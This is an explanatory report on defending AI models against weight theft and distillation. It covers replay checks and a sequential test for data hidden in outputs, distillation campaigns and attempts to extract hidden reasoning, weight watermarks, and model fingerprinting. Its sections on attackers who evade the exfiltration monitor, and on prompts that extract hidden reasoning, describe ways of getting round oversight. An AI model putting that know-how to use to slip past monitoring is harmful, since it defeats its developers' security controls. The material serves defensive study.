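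Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored all three of these papers, so a measurement from outside the group is useful. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) found slowdowns of 146 to 254 times on ordinary prompts, but only 60 to 118 times when the attacker also chose the prompts.

A developer can replay a random sample of replies instead of all of them. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. The thief must not be able to predict which replies the developer will pick, and the developer still has to distinguish replies that contain hidden data from those that fail to match for harmless reasons.

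### Adding up evidence across responses

Mismatches are too common to investigate individually. In tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, between 41% and 87% of responses with no hidden data contained at least one, depending on the model. But a thief has to cause extra mismatches to hide data, and these add up over many responses.

For each of seven thresholds, from zero to a little over 2, their software records whether a response contains a mismatch at a position where the gap between the two highest totals exceeded that threshold. It first examines 250 responses from a period when the developer trusts the server. It uses half of them to set the thresholds and the other half to estimate *q*, the share of innocent responses with such a mismatch. A small sample can underestimate this share, so the software uses a cautious upper limit. Even if none of the 125 responses contains a mismatch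 above a particular threshold, it sets *q* to about 5.6%.

It then accumulates evidence by betting, like the watermark test that can run while text arrives. The evidence `M` starts at 1, and each response multiplies it by a factor:

`M_new = M_old · [1 + λ·(A − q)]`

`A` is 1 if the response contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the bet, `λ`, depends only on earlier responses:

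`λ = (r − q) / (q·(1 − q))`

The software limits the formula's value of `λ` to the range from 0 to 0.5/*q*. To get the estimated rate *r* for response number *j*, it counts the earlier responses with a mismatch, adds one half, and divides the total by *j*. If *q* is correct, the factor averages exactly 1 on innocent responses, as it did for unwatermarked text.

The table follows one threshold with a *q* of 10%, which caps the bet at 5.

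| Response | Estimated rate *r* | Bet `λ` | Mismatch above the threshold? | Factor | Evidence `M` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 4.44 | Yes | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 75% | 5 | No | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 4.44 | Yes | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 62.5% | 5 | Yes | 5.5 | 68.8 |
| 5 | 70% | 5 | Yes | 5.5 | 378 |

The software raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 200, which happens here at the fifth response. If the first four responses had contained no such mismatch, the evidence would have fallen to 0.42 and stayed there until the estimated rate rose above 10%, because the software stops betting below that rate. The full method averages the evidence for all seven thresholds, so the evidence for a single threshold has to reach 1,400 to raise the alarm by itself.

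By Ville's inequality, the chance that an honest server's evidence ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The chance that the estimates of *q* are too low despite the caution adds at most another 0.5%. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. This limit applies to each stream of responses, so monitoring 1,000 servers separately could produce up to ten false alarms on average over their whole lives.

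### What the test caught and what it missed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated two attackers. The less informed one knows the model's probabilities but not the random numbers, so it can't tell which token the checker expects. The test detected this attacker in all 1,000 trial streams on each of four models, typically after 6 to 14 responses, and flagged no innocent streams.

The better informed attacker also knows the seed, and can choose to interfere only where two tokens nearly tie. The mismatches then resemble innocent ones, but the attacker has fewer places to hide data. The table gives the share of attack streams that the test detected within 250 responses, with hidden bits per token in brackets.

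| Model | Slow theft | Medium | Fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The test almost completely failed on the last two models. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and their honest runs produced more mismatches at wide gaps, which made the attacker's hidden data harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

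For comparison, the researchers built a simple alarm that used the earlier classification and went off at the first "dangerous" token. It flagged 98.4% of innocent streams on Llama-3.2-3B and all of them on the other three models, because honest sampling occasionally picks a low-ranked token, which can set off the alarm. It also missed the less informed attacker every time, because that attacker used only tokens that the model ranked highly, and the rule never labels those worse than "suspicious".

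This many false alarms is unsurprising. The 250 innocent responses contained about 52,000 to 112,000 tokens, so even a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token would produce five to eleven false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine the results for individual tokens. The failure is therefore a reason to avoid the simplest rule, but it doesn't contradict their limit on how much data a thief can hide.

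The fast attack on Qwen3-30B, one of the missed thefts, moved only about 270 bytes in 250 responses. If the servers send a terabyte of replies a day at two bytes per token, stealing a one-terabyte model at this rate would take almost a year and a half. A thief who first compressed the weights to a fourteenth of their size would need about 38 days. The test might catch such a theft with longer monitoring, or with a larger innocent sample that allowed a lower *q*, but nobody has shown this.

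Small secrets are harder to protect. At the same rate, a 256-bit encryption key fits into about 30 responses. That key could be as valuable as the weights if the thief already has an encrypted backup of them.

The 1,000 trial streams are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the researchers drew them all at random, with repetition, from the same 250 responses. The trials therefore show that the order of the responses hardly matters, but not how the test would perform on new traffic.

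### What the check depends on

The false-alarm guarantee holds only while the model, hardware, software and mix of prompts stay as they were when the developer measured the innocent rate. If any of them changes, the developer may need to measure the rate again. An attacker can also change the mix deliberately by sending unusual prompts. If a thief already controlled the server during the measurement, the checking software would treat the thief's mismatches as normal.

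The developer must also trust its records. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the log contains every reply exactly as the customer received it and that no thief can influence the seeds. If a thief can choose the seeds, a reply may carry hidden data and still match the replay perfectly. The check also doesn't cover data hidden outside the words, such as in the timing of replies.

The trusted machine needs its own copy of the weights, so it is another target. However, it only has to report whether a reply passed, so the developer can limit its outgoing traffic far more tightly than a customer-facing server's. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping it almost entirely disconnected, or running a version of the code from before the break-in. In most versions of the scheme, the machine checks replies after customers have received them, which can expose a theft but doesn't stop the first data from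 leaving. The developer could instead hold replies back until they pass, but customers would have to wait.

Replay checks have not been tested with some common ways of running models, including speculative decoding, which many services use to speed up their replies. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Rinberg and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both describe how a replay could handle this, but neither group tried it.

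Developers can also make the accomplice's job harder by withholding the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some services return along with the text. Both simulated attackers relied on these probabilities, so this blocks the attacks in the experiment, though a slower attack could work without them. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that Anthropic's standard interface doesn't provide them and that Google is phasing them out for its Gemini 3 models.

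Replaying a prompt on a trusted machine with the same seed detects only text that the model would not have written by itself. When Claude Opus 4.5 recited parts of Anthropic's unpublished document about its character, the server was working correctly, so a replay would have produced practically the same words and the reply would have passed the check.

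## Detecting the copying of a model through its answers

A replay also reveals nothing wrong with the answers that a competitor collects to train its own model. A beginner who asks how to sort a list in Python and a laboratory that wants to copy a model's programming skill can receive the same answer. A content filter checks only that answer, so it can't block the laboratory and allow the beginner. The harm comes from later using millions of answers to train a competing model.

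### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, researchers call the model that writes the answers the teacher and the model that trains on them the student. Training raises the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote, by reducing this loss:

`loss = −Σ_t log q(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))`

Here `q` is the student's probability for token `x_t`, given the prompt and the answer so far. In the earlier example, the teacher continued "The meeting was" with "short" 66.5% of the time, "long" 24.5% and "odd" 9.0%. A student that assigns each word a probability of one third has an average loss of 1.10. The loss is lowest, at 0.83, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. With enough sampled answers, the student can therefore approach the teacher's probabilities without access to them.

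A useful set of answers can be small. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, which relays a Reuters investigation, reports that in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for a Chinese model with 72 billion weights. Fifty accounts could collect 5,000 answers by asking 100 questions each. The answers can also be short, because a student model can learn from a teacher model's grades for other models' answers.

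The student has its own weights, not a copy of the teacher's, and it learns only what the questions bring out. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, explained the difference in her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. She said that distillation can't steal a whole model, but it can let a developer shorten or skip parts of its own training, mostly by supplying training data (Toner, 2026).

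### Recovering part of the weights

A provider can give away some actual weights if it returns detailed probabilities along with the text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. This layer turns a list of internal numbers, `h`, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

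`z = W·h`

Ada has about 50,000 tokens but only 1,024 internal numbers, so its 50,000 scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways. Someone who can reconstruct enough lists of scores can count those ways and then work out `W`, which contains about 51 million numbers, up to a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the scores. The researchers also found how many internal numbers GPT-3.5 Turbo has and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000.

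The last layer can't generate text by itself, and the layers that compute `h` stayed secret. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. This caused little disruption because few customers need such detailed scores. A provider can't prevent distillation by withholding the answers, because they are the product.

### Patterns across accounts

To detect distillation, a developer has to examine many requests together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Any customer might send it, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

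Software can find near-identical prompts with methods like MinHash. It can also link accounts that share a payment card or network address, or that become active at the same time. Each sign has innocent explanations. A company that builds a product on Claude sends the same instructions with every request, and its staff accounts may share a card. But such a company has little reason to spread its product over hundreds of accounts with invented owners.

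US security agencies suggest further signs of copying, including accounts that never pause, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage, and sudden changes in identifying data (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026).

A limit on each account would catch some campaigns and miss others. The averages below come from figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), except for two rows. The figures for the longer Alibaba period come from a letter Anthropic sent to two senators, reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, and the OpenAI figures come from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

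| Alleged campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |
| Zhipu, 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Attempts on OpenAI's models, 2 days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 |

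An account that sends 860 requests a day averages one every 100 seconds, day and night, which few people would do by hand. An account that sends two or six a day looks like ordinary use, so a developer can detect a copying campaign spread across such accounts only by noticing similarities between them.

### Anthropic's accusation of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 exchanges per account. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the collection took place over periods ranging from weeks to months, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

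Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratories through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts allegedly shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic says it traced the accounts to particular researchers. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

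Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Such a quick switch fits an effort to collect the best available training data, since the owner of a finished commercial product would normally test a new model before moving to it.

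Outsiders had to take all of this on trust, because Anthropic published neither the logs nor the addresses. The totals also depend on how Anthropic sorted the traffic. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic later found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts that Alibaba used, so requests that share a network don't necessarily come from the same company.

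Anthropic could see the exchanges but not the models that the laboratories trained on them. Klein called the resulting gains "substantial" but said that Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely. The three companies had not replied to Fox News when it published its story.

### Other accusations and the replies

Earlier that month, Google had also said that it had disrupted attempts to copy Gemini's reasoning that used more than 100,000 prompts, according to The Hacker News. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI, in a letter to a House committee on 12 February, accused DeepSeek of free-riding on American research and described Chinese firms using third-party services to get around access restrictions.

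In September, OpenAI linked the core of the July campaign in the table to people associated with Moonshot. It said that the attempts may not have succeeded and that it didn't know whether everyone involved belonged to one group. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that further investigation found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July. It could have used results from the smaller number of requests that had arrived since 1 July, but not from the largest bursts, which came on 24 and 25 July. Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation.

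The US government sided with the developers in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI issued the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies call distillation the core of six companies' development strategies. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1 to early 2025. Perhaps they meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the error makes the list harder to rely on.

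Toner is more cautious than the agencies. She sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but she told the senators that public information doesn't show how much this helps them. She thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation is an ordinary technique and that they would act on proven theft, according to Mediafax. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has also publicly rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses the accusations to contain Chinese developers.

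Detection and publicity don't seem to have stopped Alibaba. In its letter of 10 June, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June. In its September report, it counted 151 million between May and July. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of these came after 5 June, at more than three times the earlier daily rate. The June count may instead have missed a large part of the campaign.

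The September report also describes methods that leave less of a pattern. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. Because these prompts came from people doing real work, they lacked the repetition that exposed the data-analyst prompts. SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, so a developer that searches its logs for SenseTime's accounts may find none.

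If Anthropic's account is accurate, the forwarding put average users at risk, because some customers sent working passwords and surveillance records to a company they didn't know they were dealing with. Google had said in February that distillation doesn't typically pose that risk.

### Hiding the reasoning

The reasoning a model writes before it answers is better training data than the final answer because it includes abandoned approaches and corrections that the answer omits. Developers therefore hide this reasoning or show only a summary. Anthropic has Claude summarise its reasoning to make stolen transcripts less useful.

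A model's hidden reasoning can still leave the developer's servers. To avoid storing it, the developer sends it to the customer's computer as an encrypted block, which the customer's software returns with the next request. The customer can't read the block, but the developer's system can, so an attacker may try to get a model to reveal the contents. Researchers showed in July 2026 that this worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three companies blocked the methods the researchers had used.

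On several newer Claude models, Anthropic's system can read a block of reasoning only if it is sent from the account that created it or a linked one. Otherwise, the system drops the reasoning and continues, which may slow the next answer. A laboratory therefore can't simply move its collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

OpenAI tested its own protection with automated attacks. *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. Because the model and the safeguards changed together, the test doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

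An average is also a poor guide to the threat from an attacker who can search for the exceptions. Anthropic describes a laboratory that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. If 0.2% of 12,000 techniques worked reliably, the laboratory would have 24 to choose from. The developer's best chance of catching such an attacker may be to notice the search, since it produces thousands of failures.

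Xint, a company that looks for software flaws, found another weakness in August. The company could recover hidden reasoning through OpenAI's compaction feature, which shortens long conversations into an encrypted item. OpenAI had added protections that month, but they didn't cover compaction. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Xint didn't train a model on what it recovered, so the data's usefulness for distillation is still an inference. A developer has to protect hidden reasoning separately in every feature that processes it.

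On 12 October, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning distillers extract by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the safeguards include a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so its figure would also improve if some distillers switched to methods it can't detect. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the evidence comes from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the protection will last.

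Even when a developer hides a model's reasoning, others can still train on its final answers. Later in October, The Information reported, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models. None of the three companies immediately responded to requests for comment, according to The Indian Express's *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*.

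### What honest customers pay

Toner warned the senators that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate customers too, so companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Anthropic puts its classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to single requests, the classifier could wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million harmless ones. Clubic reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. This makes repeated probing expensive, but honest customers may also be charged for requests that were wrongly blocked.

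The US agencies recommend subtler measures, such as varying the style of answers, limiting the depth of reasoning or moving suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. A customer whom the software wrongly suspects would get worse answers, but no error message or other sign that would prompt a complaint. The people whose requests Moonshot forwarded would also have received worse answers. The measures may not stay secret, because the agencies say that Chinese companies already test the quality of answers to detect them.

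Toner prefers measures that also help against other threats, particularly information sharing between companies. If a laboratory divides its requests among Claude, GPT and Gemini, each provider sees only a fraction of the total. The companies already share some findings, but she says their lawyers advise them to limit this for fear of breaking competition law. She wants the Justice Department to clarify what sharing is allowed.

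### Watermarks that pass to the student

A developer may also find evidence in the trained student model. If the teacher's answers carry a watermark that favours secretly chosen "green" tokens, a student trained on those answers becomes slightly more likely to produce the same tokens. Tom Sander and colleagues used this effect to test whether a model was trained on watermarked text in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*.

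If the student's weights are public, the tester gives it a text and notes which token it considers most likely at each position. The tester then uses the teacher's key to count how many of these *N* tokens are green. If *G* are green, the chance that an untouched model would produce at least that many is

`P = Σ_(i=G..N) C(N, i) · γ^i · (1 − γ)^(N−i)`

where γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The formula assumes independent observations, so the tester counts each combination of preceding words and next token only once. The tester also leaves out cases where the student could have copied a green pattern from the text it was given.

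If half the vocabulary is green, at least 5,200 green tokens out of 10,000 would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests. With a million distinct positions, 50.2% green is equally strong evidence. The test can therefore detect a trace far too faint to notice in any single answer. Sander and colleagues detected it with a *p*-value below one in 100,000 when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. If the student is available only as a hosted service, the tester must work from its answers and needs far more text.

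A watermark that a student model inherits by training on another model's answers can be deliberately removed. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Leyi Pan and colleagues (2025) tested general rewording of the training text, rewording aimed at the watermark, and a correction applied to the student after training. The targeted rewording and the correction both eliminated the inherited watermark, and the correction did so while preserving what the student had learned.

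Ordinary data cleaning might also weaken a watermark by accident. OpenAI's February letter describes Chinese developers cleaning data on a large scale before training. But Zhipu allegedly used Claude to clean Claude's reasoning, and if Claude's output had been watermarked, the cleaned text would have carried a new watermark.

A positive result shows that the student trained on the teacher's text, but not how the student's developer got that text, because people post chatbots' answers all over the web. The teacher's developer also needs to have used the watermark from the start, since it can't add one to answers it has already sent.

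### Looking for the teacher without a watermark

When there is no watermark, investigators can compare how models reason. The researchers who recovered hidden reasoning in July also gave several openly available models the opening words of proprietary models' reasoning on 90 questions. On some questions, Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. But the researchers concluded that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

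Neither a DeepSeek model nor Inkling, from the US company Thinking Machines, showed such similarity to Claude. This doesn't clear DeepSeek. Anthropic accuses it of collecting over 12 million exchanges during 14 days in July, which may have been too late to affect the version tested.

A model can also pick up another model's habits indirectly. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for Inkling. If Kimi K2.5 had learned from Claude, Inkling could have picked up some of Claude's habits without its developer sending Claude a request. A similarity test might then correctly trace those habits to Claude but wrongly suggest that Inkling's developer had copied it directly.

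### Common practice and unsettled law

Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and academics routinely distil commercial models for research. Toner says most people in the field accept this research use as long as the academics don't build a competing product. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended distillation as an important principle of open-source AI and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage.

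Critics also accuse the American companies of a double standard. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books to train its models. The comparison makes Anthropic less sympathetic, but it is not evidence about whether the 24,000 accounts existed.

Distillation isn't illegal in itself. Toner describes the campaigns as a breach of the providers' terms of service, which makes them a contractual matter. A laboratory that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted those terms. She adds that recreating a competitor's training data by distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means, but lawyers still debate this. Opening accounts with stolen cards is more clearly an offence, whatever the person does with the answers.

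Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against the three laboratories when Lichtenberg wrote, the day after the accusation. If it sued, the defendants could demand to see the logs and the method it used to count 16 million exchanges.

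## Recognising a stolen model after the theft

Any model a thief builds from stolen weights descends directly from the original, whereas distilling a model produces new weights. If a suspicious model appears, the owner can look for signs of that descent. File hashes will rarely match, because retraining and compression change the file. The thief may also offer the model only as a hosted service, so outsiders can see only its answers.

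To recognise a stolen model, the owner needs a property that carries over to models derived from it and that independently trained models lack. The owner can embed this property in the weights before any theft, as a weight watermark, or look for an existing one, which researchers call a model fingerprint.

### A hidden number in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the first method for marking weights. The owner chooses a string of bits and a secret key, which is a table of random numbers with one row for each bit. To read bit *j*, the owner multiplies each weight `w_i` by the matching number `X_ji` in the key and adds up the results:

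`b_j = 1 if Σ_i X_ji·w_i ≥ 0, otherwise 0`

With weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 and a key row of 1, 2 and −1, the sum is −0.4, so the bit is 0. If the owner wants a 1 there, the weights have to shift a little. Uchida and colleagues make them shift during training, by adding a penalty to the quantity that training reduces:

`penalty = −Σ_j [b_j·log(y_j) + (1 − b_j)·log(1 − y_j)]`

Here `y_j` is the sum for bit *j*, converted to a value between 0 and 1 with the same formula as in the document classifier. The penalty is large when a sum has the wrong sign. Many different sets of weights would perform the network's task about equally well, and the penalty steers training towards one that also encodes the bits.

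They tested this on a small image classifier. The classifier misclassified 7.97% of images with a 256-bit mark and 8.04% without one. All 256 bits survived further training. They also survived in a separate test that set the smallest 65% of the marked layer's weights to zero. When 80% were set to zero, two bits were wrong. An unmarked network matches about 128 bits by chance.

Embedding a second mark with the same method did more damage, flipping 30.9% of the original bits in the smallest layer tested and 0.4% in the largest. Even at 30.9%, about 177 bits still match, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tries. But the thief can point to a second mark that can be read without errors and claim to be the owner. The real owner then has to show that the first mark is older, for example by having published a hash of the key and the bits before the theft.

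### Recording where a copy was stolen

A developer that runs its model in several data centres would also want to know which copy a thief took. Brown and colleagues, whose work on compressing stolen weights is described above, tested a watermark for this. It stores a 128-bit record of the time and place, such as the data centre or server.

The software first converts the record into a longer string with an error-correcting code, which adds check bits so that a decoder can repair some mistakes. They used a code called BCH(511,447), whose strings have 511 bits, including 64 check bits. The software then spreads these bits over randomly chosen weights in one layer, changing each weight by

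`γ = 6σ / √R`

where `σ` is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and `R` is the number of weights chosen. If a million weights carry the mark, each one changes by only 0.6% of the standard deviation. The reader adds up all million with the right signs, as in the 2017 method. The changes then add up to `R·γ`, or 6σ√R, while the weights' ordinary variation adds up to only about σ√R, so a bit stands out by six standard deviations.

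To protect the mark from retraining, the software also computes the direction in which training on one batch of text would move the weights, and keeps the mark at right angles to it. The whole calculation takes a tenth of a second on one processor.

After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the decoder recovered the whole record without a mistake. Brown and colleagues attribute the full recovery to the low error rate, but a rate near 3% would usually be too high for this code to correct. Three percent of 511 bits is about 15 errors, and the code can correct only seven, or 1.4%. At a true error rate of 3%, decoding would succeed less than 2% of the time.

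The real error rate may have been well below 3%, or the code may have been shortened. The record fills only 128 of the 447 data bits, and dropping the 319 empty ones leaves a 192-bit string, in which seven errors are 3.6%. The paper doesn't show which explanation is right. This hardly matters for proving ownership, because the owner can compare the raw bits with the marks on file. A 97% match is overwhelming evidence when an unmarked model would match about half the bits.

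The bigger weakness is that the mark was tested against only mild changes to the model. Meta retrained one version of Llama 2 on 500 billion tokens to make it better at programming, about 400,000 times as much text as this test used. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal, and they report no test of the mark against the extreme compression they studied in the same paper. A thief can also reorder a model's neurons without changing its answers, which moves marked weights to new positions. The owner would have to restore the order before reading the mark.

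### The Miqu leak

At the end of January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a compressed model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that Mistral, a French AI company, offered only as a hosted service. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked Miqu. He said it was an old model that Mistral had given to selected customers, although a VentureBeat headline cited in *ProFLingo* (2024) called it a "new open source AI model".

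Mensch also described the leaked copy as watermarked. Uchida and colleagues suggested in 2017 that owners mark each recipient's copy differently, as with the individually worded memos described earlier. Mistral hasn't said publicly whether it identified the customer from such a mark.

Mensch said that Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released. A test for shared ancestry should therefore match Miqu with Llama 2 and every other model built on it. To show that Miqu came from Mistral, an investigator would need a mark that only Mistral's version had, or evidence that Miqu was closer to Mistral's version than to Meta's.

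After the model leaked, Mistral made no serious attempt to get it back. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the uploader might consider attribution.

### Comparing two models' internal responses

Most models have no watermark in their weights, and an owner can't add one to a stolen copy. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares what happens inside two models when both process the same text. The text is 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

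As a model processes a question, each layer produces a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, each list has 4,096 numbers, and REEF records the one after the 18th layer. It then measures how similar a model's lists are for different questions, and compares those similarities between the two models. If two questions produce similar lists in the original, they should also do so in a descendant. Comparing the two models' lists number by number wouldn't work, because a thief may have reordered the neurons or removed some.

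The software subtracts the average list from each list. For every pair of questions *i* and *j*, it then multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, which gives `K(i,j)`. It does this for both models, *A* and *B*, and calculates a score called centered kernel alignment (CKA):

`CKA = Σ_ij K_A(i,j)·K_B(i,j) / √(Σ_ij K_A(i,j)² · Σ_ij K_B(i,j)²)`

Suppose model *A* has two neurons, and its lists for three questions are (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A copy with the two neurons swapped has (0, 2), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). All the products `K(i,j)` stay the same, so the score is 1. Another model has (−1, 1), (2, 0) and (−1, −1), and its score is 28/40, or 0.7.

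In the main experiment, models derived from Llama-2-7B scored 0.96 against it on average, and unrelated models scored 0.24. The score also stayed high after changes that made older methods fail. The table shows this score alongside results from a direct comparison of the weights and from HuRef, which compares combinations of weights chosen so that reordering shouldn't affect them. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

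| Change to Llama-2-7B | Direct comparison | HuRef | REEF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained on 5 million tokens | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Retrained on 1.8 billion tokens | 0.025 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Retrained on 500 billion tokens | 0.011 | 0.255 | 0.995 |
| Cut to 1.3 billion weights and retrained | 0.000 | 0.351 | 0.968 |
| Neurons reordered | 0.000 | 0.192 | 1.000 |

Merging, in which someone averages the weights of several models, did not prevent detection either. A merged model scored between 0.94 and 0.96 against each of its three parents.

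The results are less clear for a model trained on the output probabilities of two others. It scored 0.67 and 0.62 against them, well above the average for unrelated models, even though training on outputs doesn't copy weights. For a second model of this kind, the paper reports three scores of 0.93 or higher, but they match three scores for pruned models to four decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error.

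CKA also has a statistical flaw, because two models can score high without being related if the lists are long and the questions few. Long lists of random numbers are all about equally different from one another, and the formula counts this as agreement. For purely random lists of length *d* and *n* questions, the expected score is roughly

`d / (d + n)`

which, with 200 questions, is 0.976 for lists of 8,192 numbers and 0.95 for lists of 4,096. Real models' lists aren't random, which is why unrelated models scored far lower in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Still, a score of 0.95 is not strong evidence until the tester knows what unrelated models score under the same conditions. A corrected version of CKA removes this bias, and asking more questions reduces it.

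Identifying a model's source among many candidates is harder than comparing one pair. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) describes a rerun of REEF on 34 public models. REEF ranked the right source first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21, so an investigator who relied only on the top-ranked candidate would have named the wrong source in seven cases.

### From a score to a probability

A similarity score of 0.9 means different things under different methods, because each has its own scale. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) instead estimates how likely a match is to arise by chance.

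One method compares the tables in which two models store a list of numbers for each token. It takes the tokens that both models share and calculates the rotation that best turns one table into the other. Rotating all of a model's internal numbers together, with matching changes in every layer, wouldn't change its answers, so training puts little pressure on them to rotate. The random starting weights therefore largely fix their orientation permanently. Matching a descendant to its parent takes almost no rotation, while the rotation between two independently trained models is random.

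The software writes the rotation as a square table with *n* rows, where *n* is the number of values stored per token. The sum of its diagonal, called the trace, is *n* for identical models and usually between −2 and 2 for unrelated ones. Because a thief may have reordered the values, the software looks for the order that gives the largest trace, *T*. The chance of a trace that large between unrelated models is then approximately at most

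`p = n! · exp(−T²/2)`

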